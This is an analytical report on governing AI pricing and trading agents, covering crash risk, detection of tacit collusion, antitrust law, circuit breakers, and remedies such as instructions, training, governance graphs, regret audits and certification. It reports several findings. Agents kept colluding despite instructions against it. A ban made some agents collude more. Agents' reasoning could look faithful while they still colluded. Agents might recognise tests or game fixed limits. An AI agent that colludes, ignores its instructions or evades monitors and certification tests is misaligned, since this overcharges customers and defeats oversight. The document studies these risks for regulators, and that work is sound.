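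Crashes do offer better warning signs. Breeden (2026) argues in *This time is different?* that crises "do not arrive without warning", because borrowing and complexity build up first. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that leveraged trading was growing, including among individual investors. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote that leverage can reinforce a rising market and "intensify declines" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*).

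A regulator who knows how much funds have borrowed can estimate how far a fall would spread, as in the indebted fund example. But the estimate depends on funds following a known rule, which language models may not do. In the European Central Bank's experiment with fund investors, models given identical instructions often formed different assumptions about the market, especially when uncertainty was moderate, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*.

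Market crashes and outside shocks such as earthquakes are about equally hard to forecast. Scientists can estimate the odds of an earthquake better than regulators can estimate the odds of a crash, but regulators can see more of what leads up to the event. Neither can predict the date. High leverage can last for years without a crash, which makes it easy to ignore as a warning.

### Detection

Instruments detect an earthquake within seconds. A market crash is also easy to notice, although US regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of the May 2010 crash. Collusion is much harder to notice because the market stays calm.

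Language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, which seems to give regulators a way to examine their decisions. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether a regulator could rely on that text. They put copies of nine models into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds and compared what the agents wrote with what they did.

The first comparison was about causes. A separate language model listed every cause and effect in an agent's reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects my sales". Statistical tests on the record of prices, sales and profits then determined which of these actually helped to predict which. The second comparison was about intent, meaning whether agents that wrote cooperatively also priced cooperatively. These are some of the results, with profits on the earlier index, where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel:

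| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Match between stated and actual causes, two sellers (0 to 1) | Profit index, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | −1.57 |

The Sonnet and Llama agents have almost the same score for how well their reasoning matches their behaviour, although the Sonnet agents earned nearly the full monopoly profit and the Llama agents lost money. The GPT-5 agents described their own reactions most accurately and still earned far more than they would have under competition. An auditor looking for reasoning that doesn't fit the behaviour would clear GPT-5 and investigate Llama, even though Llama's low prices benefited customers.

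The paper's subtitle, which says that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, overstates the results. The two Claude models wrote about cooperating and then set prices cooperatively, so a person reading their notes could have caught them. None of the open models wrote anything cooperative, and with two sellers all but one of them earned less than the competitive profit. In this sample, reading the models' notes for intent might have worked fairly well, though GPT-5 is the doubtful case.

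The evidence is also limited. In the three-seller markets, each model had only three runs with each prompt, and Sonnet's average of 0.41 with one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.69. Lee and Park count high profits as collusion without testing whether a rival would punish a price cut. An agent that has failed to find a profitable cut may have no plan to collude, and its reasoning could accurately show none.

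Their advice to audit prices rather than rely on the reasoning is still sound. They also suggest asking an agent how it would respond to moves its rival hasn't made, though an agent that recognises the test may answer differently. A regulator can at least copy a software agent and test it repeatedly, which is impossible with a fault line or a human cartel, but it first needs a reason to look and access to the agent. Collusion is therefore clearly harder to detect than an outside shock, while a crash is harder to explain but no harder to detect.

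### Responsibility

An insurer can pay for earthquake damage without finding anyone at fault, but a court can fine a seller for fixing prices only if it finds that the seller broke the law. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, this means joining an agreement that restrains trade.

There is a good reason to require an agreement. A shop that watches its rivals and picks its own best price is doing what any competitor does, and a court can hardly order it to stop watching them. An agreement gives a court something definite to forbid, which is missing when two agents reach a price of 5.5 separately.

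In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for the hotels and the software company, holding that competitors don't restrain trade simply by each buying the same product. The guests hadn't claimed that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another, and each hotel was free to ignore the recommended price.

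RealPage's rent-setting software was different because it used landlords' private data. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, bases the government's case on two kinds of agreement. Landlords agreed to share daily details of their leases for use in one another's pricing. They also agreed with RealPage to use its software as designed, knowing this would probably align their rents.

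In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to set rents, though it may still train its models on such data that is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The Justice Department's later proposed judgment for Willow Bridge refers to the RealPage judgment as already entered. Willow Bridge would have to let the government inspect its pricing code, which shows how an algorithm works much more directly than emails do.

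Private and state cases have moved at different speeds. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The landlord LivCor had settled with nine states for $7 million in June (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). Other claims are unresolved. States have argued that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage doesn't end their own case against the company (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*), and a judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's lawsuit (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). Settlements also leave open the central question of whether using the software amounts to an agreement, because a court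 no longer has to rule on it.

Some states have changed the law. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data. The law bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and it bans pressuring someone else to adopt the method's prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

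New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further but applies only to housing. It covers software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow its recommendations count as having agreed not to compete, even if they never spoke to each other. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

European law also starts from contact between firms. Article 101 of the EU treaty and the UK's Competition Act ban agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination, but allow firms to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm. That helps when software carries out a human agreement, as in a 2016 UK case about two poster sellers who used repricing programs to avoid undercutting each other on Amazon.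 The UK's competition authority can also order changes when an investigation finds that some feature of a market harms competition, even if no one has broken the law.

| Law | What it requires | Two agents that separately settle on 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, Section 1 | An agreement that restrains trade | Not covered |
| California's AB 325 | A shared pricing method, plus conspiracy or coercion | Not covered |
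| New York's rent law | Landlords relying on software that pools landlords' data | Not covered |
| EU Article 101 and the UK Competition Act | An agreement or concerted practice | Probably not covered |
| UK market investigations | A feature of the market that harms competition | Possibly covered, with changes to the market instead of fines |

The recent laws and cases have closed much of the gap for software that pools rivals' data, but they have done little about separate agents that watch public prices. Two such agents could obey every data restriction in the RealPage settlement and still charge the monopoly price.

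Crashes raise a similar problem, because each firm that sells may be acting lawfully. Hall argued in 2024 that a manager who chooses a complex trading program over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that comes from the difference. That is a good rule for one faulty program but much harder to apply when a hundred programs each contribute a little. Even finding the right firm can be difficult. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, and that questions of liability and compensation remain unresolved. Assigning responsibility is therefore harder than after an outside shock, when there may be nobody to blame and recovery can begin anyway.

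### How traders respond to a halt

Circuit breakers give the longest record of how market participants react to a safety rule. Researchers call a rush to trade before a halt the "magnet effect" because the price seems drawn towards the limit that triggers the halt.

A fund that can sell a share now for 96 or expect 96.5 later would normally wait. But if a trading halt would leave it unable to meet a margin call, at a cost of 5 per share, waiting is worth only 96.5 − 5h, where h is the chance of a halt. Once h exceeds 10%, the fund sells immediately. Its sale pushes the price closer to the limit that triggers a halt and raises h for everyone else, so the halt rule can create the same kind of rush as in Danielsson and Uthemann's run-or-stay game.

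China's experience in January 2016 looks like a clear example of how hard it can be to govern risks that arise within a market. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming the fall reached 7%. On Thursday 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour, including the 15-minute pause. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

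Shares were already weak, and investors were worried about the economy and the currency, so the rule didn't cause all of the selling. But its two limits were too close together. After a 5% fall, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that the market would shut at 7%. On US exchanges the first limit is 7% and the second is 13%. In March 2020 the first limit halted trading on four days, and the market never reached the second. The Federal Reserve was supporting markets at the same time, so the halts alone don't explain this.

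Research on the magnet effect is mixed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a model and finds that a coming halt can lower prices and increase volatility. A 2003 study of Taiwan's stock market found that prices accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but it found only weak evidence of this for the lower limit. In Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction, a 2007 study found no magnet effect. Traders have less reason to rush before a short pause that ends with a chance to trade than before a halt that may last until the next day.

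Halts can also cause problems when related assets stop trading at different times. On the morning of 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower, and the rules for individual securities triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders couldn't safely buy an underpriced fund and sell the shares it held when some of those shares had stopped trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded more than 20% below its previous close, while the index was down about 5%. Some halts interrupted price recoveries. Exchanges later changed how they reopen securities after a halt.

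By comparison, the five-second pause in May 2010 worked well. Most traders had no warning of it, and it ended before anyone had much reason to fear being trapped. A learning agent might come to anticipate such a pause, but it would gain little by selling early to avoid a halt of a few seconds.

Kill switches are common at individual firms. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. This kind of switch suits a fault like Knight Capital's. A switch for all AI trading has no comparable track record, and Brunnermeier doubts that a regulator would dare to use it.

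The Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank are now jointly studying herding. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know what makes the agents' decisions more alike. A second BIS document, also titled *Project Logos*, adds that they will examine how stress amplifies this similarity and which interventions change it. The work could also cover the market-wide stops that Breeden has raised. Bruce's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April 2026 it would focus on herding that deepens sell-offs.

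The project was still under way in November 2026. To be useful on trading halts, it would need to run the same agents through several crises under the same rule, because an agent's response to its first halt can't show whether it will learn to sell before the next one.

By this test, market risks are harder to govern because, unlike earthquakes, they can arrive early in response to a rule. The size of the problem depends heavily on the rule, though, as the difference between China's limits and American ones suggests.

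### Risks that a rule can remove

The same reactions are also the best argument against the view that these risks are harder to govern. A government can't prevent an earthquake, but if people create a risk by following rules and incentives, changing those can reduce the risk at its source, and sometimes remove it.

Deposit insurance is the clearest example. In the run-or-stay game, a trader who stayed lost 4 if the market broke. Suppose the government promises to cover that loss. Staying then pays either 6 or nothing, so nobody gains by running. The market survives, and the government never has to pay. The guarantee prevents the disaster it covers, whereas fire insurance at best leaves the number of fires unchanged.

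Deposit insurance has limits, which AI agents could expose. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that agents could speed up deposit runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Insurance covers deposits only up to a maximum, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above it when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. An agent might also move fully insured money to earn more interest elsewhere. Guarantees also encourage banks to take risks, which is why governments combine them with capital rules.

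The UK bond crisis of September 2022 shows both kinds of remedy. Pension funds had used borrowed money to hold government bonds. When a tax-cutting budget sent bond prices down, lenders demanded more collateral, the funds sold bonds to raise it, and prices fell further. The Bank of England stopped this cycle by buying £19.3 billion of bonds over about two and a half weeks. Regulators then told the funds to hold enough in reserve to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, considerably more than the rise that had caused the crisis. Although the budget was a shock from outside the market, regulators could act on the forced selling it set off within the market.

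Even collusion can collapse once someone exposes it. After newspapers reported in May 1994 that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, dealers in several of the biggest shares began using them almost overnight, and the gap between buying and selling prices fell by nearly half without a new rule. But those dealers were people who feared lawsuits. An AI agent with no such fear would keep its prices up until its owner modified it.

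The argument that these risks are no harder to govern than outside shocks is strongest for crashes. Regulators know that leverage and shared selling rules make crashes worse, and they can limit leverage and make selling rules more varied. Kohli's remedies worked well in simulation, and nobody has a comparable way to prevent earthquakes. The obstacle is mostly political, because firms give up profit in good years for a benefit they share with everyone else. Some borrowing will also move to funds outside the rules.

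The case is much weaker for separately owned pricing agents. A regulator could in principle make undercutting more profitable or limit what agents can see, but it would first have to find a harm that looks like an ordinary price, and then have legal authority to act when nobody has agreed to fix prices. Existing tools are less able to handle this danger than any other considered here, and it causes no emergency that would force a government to develop better ones.

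## Whether agents can be made to act as regulators intend

Regulatory intent is the purpose of a rule, as distinct from its wording. A shop could instruct its pricing agent not to collude with competitors. In the earlier example of two sellers, the agent might then keep its price at 5.5 without contacting its rival, because it predicts that a price cut would start a price war. A court would probably find that the agent had obeyed the instruction. But customers would still pay the monopoly price, and competition law exists to give them the prices that independent sellers would charge.

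Sometimes an agent has to break the wording of one rule to serve the law's purpose. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulate a self-driving car that must decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass. A pricing agent banned from matching competitors' prices could face a similar choice when wholesale costs rise, because every seller then has a good reason to charge more.

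### Telling an agent not to collude

The easiest method is to instruct the agents. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. In a market where the product costs sellers 1 and the Nash price is 1.47, two patient agents charged 2.31 without the instruction and an average of 1.04 over five runs with it.

The agents obeyed, but they didn't compete normally. By the market's demand formula, each seller would earn about 0.022 per period at that price, a tenth of what it would earn at the Nash price. A seller that deleted the instruction while its rival kept it could charge 1.33 and earn 0.078, more than three times as much. Adding the instruction costs nothing, but firms have a financial reason to leave it out, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could verify which instructions a firm uses.

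The instruction may not have taught the agents to avoid collusion. Two impatient agents charged about 1.05 without it, so agents using this model seem to price close to cost whenever they aren't trying to keep prices up.

Instructions have worked less well on other models. DeepSeek-R1 agents kept colluding after researchers told them not to, according to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Garra gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a milder warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. With the prompt that discouraged undermining profits, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of seven runs stayed above the Nash price.

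In another market, an instruction not to collude made GPT-5-mini collude more. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, told agents not to coordinate output, divide the market or restrict production. With this instruction, the average collusion score for two GPT-5-mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. Across all the models tested, the share of runs with severe collusion fell only from 50% to 44%.

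Differences between the two markets probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent that sets a price can charge less to show that it isn't colluding. In the second market, each agent chose how much to make of two products, one of which it could make more cheaply than its rival. The prompt told it to maximise its own profit and not to specialise, and those goals partly conflict.

### Training on economic games

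A developer can also try to change a model's general preferences. Chen, Hansen and Lu propose doing this with the games that economists use to study people (*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*). In a trust game, for example, one player decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and the other decides whether to return some of it or keep it all. An evaluator can vary the payoffs to estimate how much weight a model gives to its own earnings, to fairness, and to a "Kantian" concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The developer then chooses the weights it wants, works out what an agent with those weights would do in many games, and trains the model on the answers.

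The choices of GPT-4o, now an old model, showed an aversion to being better off than the other player that was almost three times as strong as people's (0.67 against 0.24). Its Kantian weight was close to zero, compared with 0.10 for people. Its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Chen and colleagues call such models "nice but naïve".

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used this method to make a self-interested version of GPT-4o and a moral one with some Kantian concern. A few hundred training examples were enough to change how each version set prices:

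| Version | Prompt that discourages undermining profits | Prompt that encourages competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the Nash price |
| Self-interested | Above the Nash price | At the Nash price |
| Moral | Above the Nash price, but lowest of the three | Well below the Nash price |

The two papers share three authors but report different prices for the self-interested version under the first prompt. Lu and colleagues report a price moderately above the Nash price, while Chen and colleagues report the monopoly price.

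The moral version's low prices are odd. A seller that asks what would happen if both sellers charged its price should lean towards the monopoly price, where both earn the most. In the earlier two-seller example, sellers that weighted this question and their own profit equally would charge 4.6 instead of 4. The moral version may have learned a looser idea of decency that extends to customers, who don't appear in any of the three training games. That would be good for buyers, but the preferences the researchers trained for would then not explain the prices they got.

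Like a law-following agent, the moral version costs its owner profit when a rival uses the self-interested one. Training was also only partly effective, because the moral version still charged more than the Nash price when prompted to protect profits.

### Penalties inside the market

Instructions and training leave collusion as profitable as before. Garra also tested a hidden regulator that reduced the agents' profits when prices stayed above the Nash price. The reduction was greater when the overcharge was large or lasted a long time. The agents saw only their lower profits. The average price fell to 1.51, but three of seven runs stayed above the Nash price.

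Sellers could still profit from moderate collusion under this penalty. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, Garra's formula takes 0.163 of each seller's 0.338 profit, leaving the seller with less than the 0.223 it would earn in competition. But if both sellers charged 1.65, each would keep about 0.269 after the penalty, a fifth more than in competition. The agents in the experiment ended up well below that price. A more capable pair might find it and could then overcharge customers indefinitely while paying a small penalty. Garra's regulator also knew the exact Nash price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

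Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a fuller set of rules, which they call a governance graph. It is a public document, fixed before trading starts, that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended. It can return to active when a penalty expires or after it has changed its behaviour. Each round works as follows:

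1. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks four signals: whether firms change their output together, whether their output stays unusually similar, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm specialises in one product.
2. If a signal crosses its limit, the program opens a case and requests one of the permitted moves.
3. A second program checks that the rules allow the move, applies it, and records the evidence and the decision in a log that nobody can edit later.
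4. Before its next decision, each agent receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

The fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that has two clean rounds earns a credit that lowers the fine by one level. A suspended firm can't produce anything for several rounds.

The agents traded in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. There were two firms and two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were reversed. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity produced. If the firms split the market completely, each making only the product it could make for 40, each would earn a profit of 1,800 per round instead of 1,444 in competition. To deter this, the chance of a fine multiplied by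 its size must be at least the gain of 356. A fine of 35% of the 1,800 profit would have to be at least 56% likely, and a fine of 100% at least 20% likely.

The researchers ran each set of rules 90 times, using three AI models paired with themselves and with one another:

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban only | 44.4% | 3.02 |
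| Governance graph | 5.6% | 1.82 |

This large difference appeared in all six pairings. But the system had to keep punishing the agents, sanctioning at least one firm in 81 of the 90 governed runs and imposing 427 fines. The governed agents also received feedback every round, while the agents with only a written ban did not. A third group that received the same feedback but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

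A bigger problem is the collusion score, because it depends on how firms divide the products and ignores what customers pay. Two of the four monitored signals, concentration and specialisation, also determine the score, so the system penalised agents for the very things that the researchers then measured. The market's own formulas show how far the score can be from the price:

| What each firm makes (cheaper product / dearer product) | Price | Profit per firm | Score |
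|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7 (competition) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 / 0 (complete split) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4, severe |
| 80 / 5 (lopsided split) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4, severe |
| 35 / 20 (both cut output by a quarter) | 72.5 | 1,588 | 0 |

Agents often settled on roughly this lopsided split in the earlier experiment that this one repeats. The split counts as severe collusion even though customers pay less than they would under competition. In the last row, customers pay the highest price of all, but the score is zero because both firms have cut output of each product by the same proportion. Concentration and specialisation would be the same as under competition, so the firms could avoid triggering either signal.

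The profit figures don't establish how much the ungoverned agents were overcharging, because the paper appears to compare profit from a whole run with profit from one round of competition. Runs lasted at least 25 rounds, so the two ungoverned firms together earned at most about 3,190 per round, compared with 2,889 in competition and 3,600 with a complete split. The governance graph results are good evidence that enforced rules change agents' behaviour more than written ones do, but weak evidence that customers would benefit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to game fixed limits.

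The market's operator would pay for the monitoring. Sellers in that market couldn't opt out, but they could move to one without such rules.

### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can make price cuts more profitable by showing the cheaper seller to more customers. The economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied this idea. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) uses a market modelled on theirs, in which the platform shows only sellers priced at or below a ceiling. One version sets the ceiling at the lower of the two sellers' prices, within certain limits.

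In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller can normally gain at most 0.074 in one period by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. A platform rule of showing only the cheapest seller would raise that gain to about 0.214, but it would also make a later price war much harsher, because the sellers would undercut each other almost down to cost. These effects nearly cancel out, so the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price is about 0.39 with or without the rule.

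A simple display rule would therefore do little to stop collusion between patient sellers that punish price cuts. It should work much better on agents that charge high prices only because they've never found a profitable cut. To break up collusion between sellers that punish cuts, the platform could keep favouring the seller that cut its price, even for some time after its rival had matched it. Johnson and colleagues' simulations likewise suggested that a platform may have to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally.

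When a platform steers buyers to cheap sellers, customers have fewer products to choose from and the platform may earn less. *Price Competition Under Platform-Mediated Search* (2024) finds that a platform earns more by ranking sellers by their ratings than by listing the cheapest first. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023), a recommendation system that maximises the platform's revenue leads sellers to keep prices relatively high. A platform that steers buyers to cheap sellers could also lose sellers to one that doesn't, so regulators may have to make steering compulsory. The rule would need to cover the full price, including delivery, or an agent could list a product cheaply and charge more for delivery.

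### Checking prices in hindsight

An audit can leave both the agent and the market alone and examine the prices that the agent charged. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, ask whether a seller could have earned more by replacing each price it used with a different one. They call the possible gain calibrated regret:

regret = the highest possible average of [profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price]

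The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed. Suppose both sellers in the earlier example charged 5.5 every day. Each earned 20.25 and could have earned 22.78 by charging 4.375, so its regret is 2.53. If both had charged the Nash price of 4, regret would be zero. By design, the test excludes the risk that a price cut would have started a price war, because fear of retaliation sustains tacit collusion. Both kinds of high-priced pair that Tran and Yu trained would therefore fail the test, whether or not the agents would have punished a price cut. An auditor can apply the test without reading the agent's reasoning or finding an agreement.

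The replacement has to apply to each price separately. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it would pass a simpler test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this. Sellers can still respond to shared news, as hotels do when they all charge more on busy days.

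The original audit needs a record of sales, prices and the algorithm's probability of choosing each price to estimate what other prices would have earned. It also requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this second requirement. For prices the seller never tried, they assume the highest regret that fits the data, so a seller can avoid some prices and still pass if the rest of its record is good enough.

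The audit's main loophole is that it accepts any cost within a range, because the regulator may not know what a product costs the seller. In the two-seller example, a price of 5.5 would be the best reply to a rival's price of 5.5 if each unit cost 3.25 instead of 1. A regulator that accepted costs up to 3.25 would therefore pass two sellers charging the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning sellers, which failed the audit when the range was narrow and passed when it was too wide. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

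The audit can also fail harmless sellers. The GPT-5-mini agents that obeyed the instruction not to collude charged 1.04 when 1.33 would have earned them more, so they would fail unless the regulator believed their costs were about half the true figure. A shop that charges low prices for a month to attract regular customers could fail too. Regulators could add an exception for prices that are too low.

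Honest sellers give up little by complying, since a seller that passes the audit is already charging close to its most profitable price for the day, which it can do whatever its rivals do. Collecting the data is a bigger burden for small shops, which may take years to make enough sales for a reliable test. Sellers that profit from collusion would skip the audit if it were voluntary, so Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators require it.

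### Certifying agents before they trade

An audit finds collusion only after customers have overpaid. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that agents should have to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1 agents were steered towards either very collusive or very competitive prices, and another language model couldn't tell which were which from their written reasoning. If neither the owner's prompt nor the agent's reasoning reveals an intention to collude, courts have little evidence to rely on, so the paper proposes requiring firms to show that their agents compete.

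This would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may legally follow a rival's price. The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is hard to sustain and prove, and that AI agents make it easier to sustain. That argument depends on agents being good at tacit collusion, and Tran and Yu's tests confirmed this for only some of them.

Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of testing in advance, because no test can cover every situation an agent will meet. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. As a partial answer, Chen and colleagues suggest that evaluators vary the payoffs and the story around each game so that an agent can't memorise fair-looking answers, and that the law treat software that detects tests as an illegal device. They would also tie each certificate to a particular model,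 prompt, set of tools and market, and require a new test whenever one of these changes. This could be expensive for a firm that updates its agent every week.

Choosing which opponents to test an agent against may be even harder. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents kept prices high when paired with the partner they had trained with, but much less so with a new one. An agent could therefore pass every test against the regulator's sample agents and then collude with a competitor it meets in practice. Evaluators would have to test it against copies of itself and against its likely rivals, so the rivals' owners would have to provide access.

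Firms that buy pricing agents may prefer uncertified ones, since collusion is profitable. Chen and colleagues suggest giving certified developers some protection from negligence claims, or requiring firms to buy insurance so that insurers demand certificates. These incentives would work for harms that lead to lawsuits, but tacit collusion is mostly legal. An insurer would rarely have to pay for it, and so would have little reason to charge a firm more for using a colluding agent. Certification would probably have to be compulsory, and the regulator would then have to answer Pinter's question of how much firms should spend on verification.

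### What a live trial would need

No test of these methods has used competing firms with real customers. A large marketplace could run one by choosing several hundred products whose sellers use pricing agents. It should randomly assign whole product markets rather than individual sellers, because sellers in the same market affect one another. Some markets would get a written ban, some a display rule, some an audit with penalties, and some no change.

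If prices in similar markets typically differ by about 10%, the trial would need around 63 markets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in price. Sellers would have to give the researchers their true costs, at least in confidence. The researchers should measure the total price customers pay, including delivery. They should also count the sellers that leave the market, because a method that pushes prices down to cost for three months but drives out half the sellers has failed.

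The trial should last long enough for agents to learn the new rules and for firms to change models at least once. Its designers should also pay a separate team to build agents that satisfy the rules but keep prices high. Two firms could do this in the Cournot market by cutting all their output by a quarter. In markets where prices fell, researchers could force price cuts, as proposed earlier for field data, to check whether rivals still punish undercutting.

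The most convincing result would be for total prices to fall towards the estimated Nash price and stay there after software updates, even when the hired team tries to beat the rules. If concentration, regret or test scores improved but customers paid the same, the agents would have learned to satisfy the regulator's measure without serving the measure's purpose.
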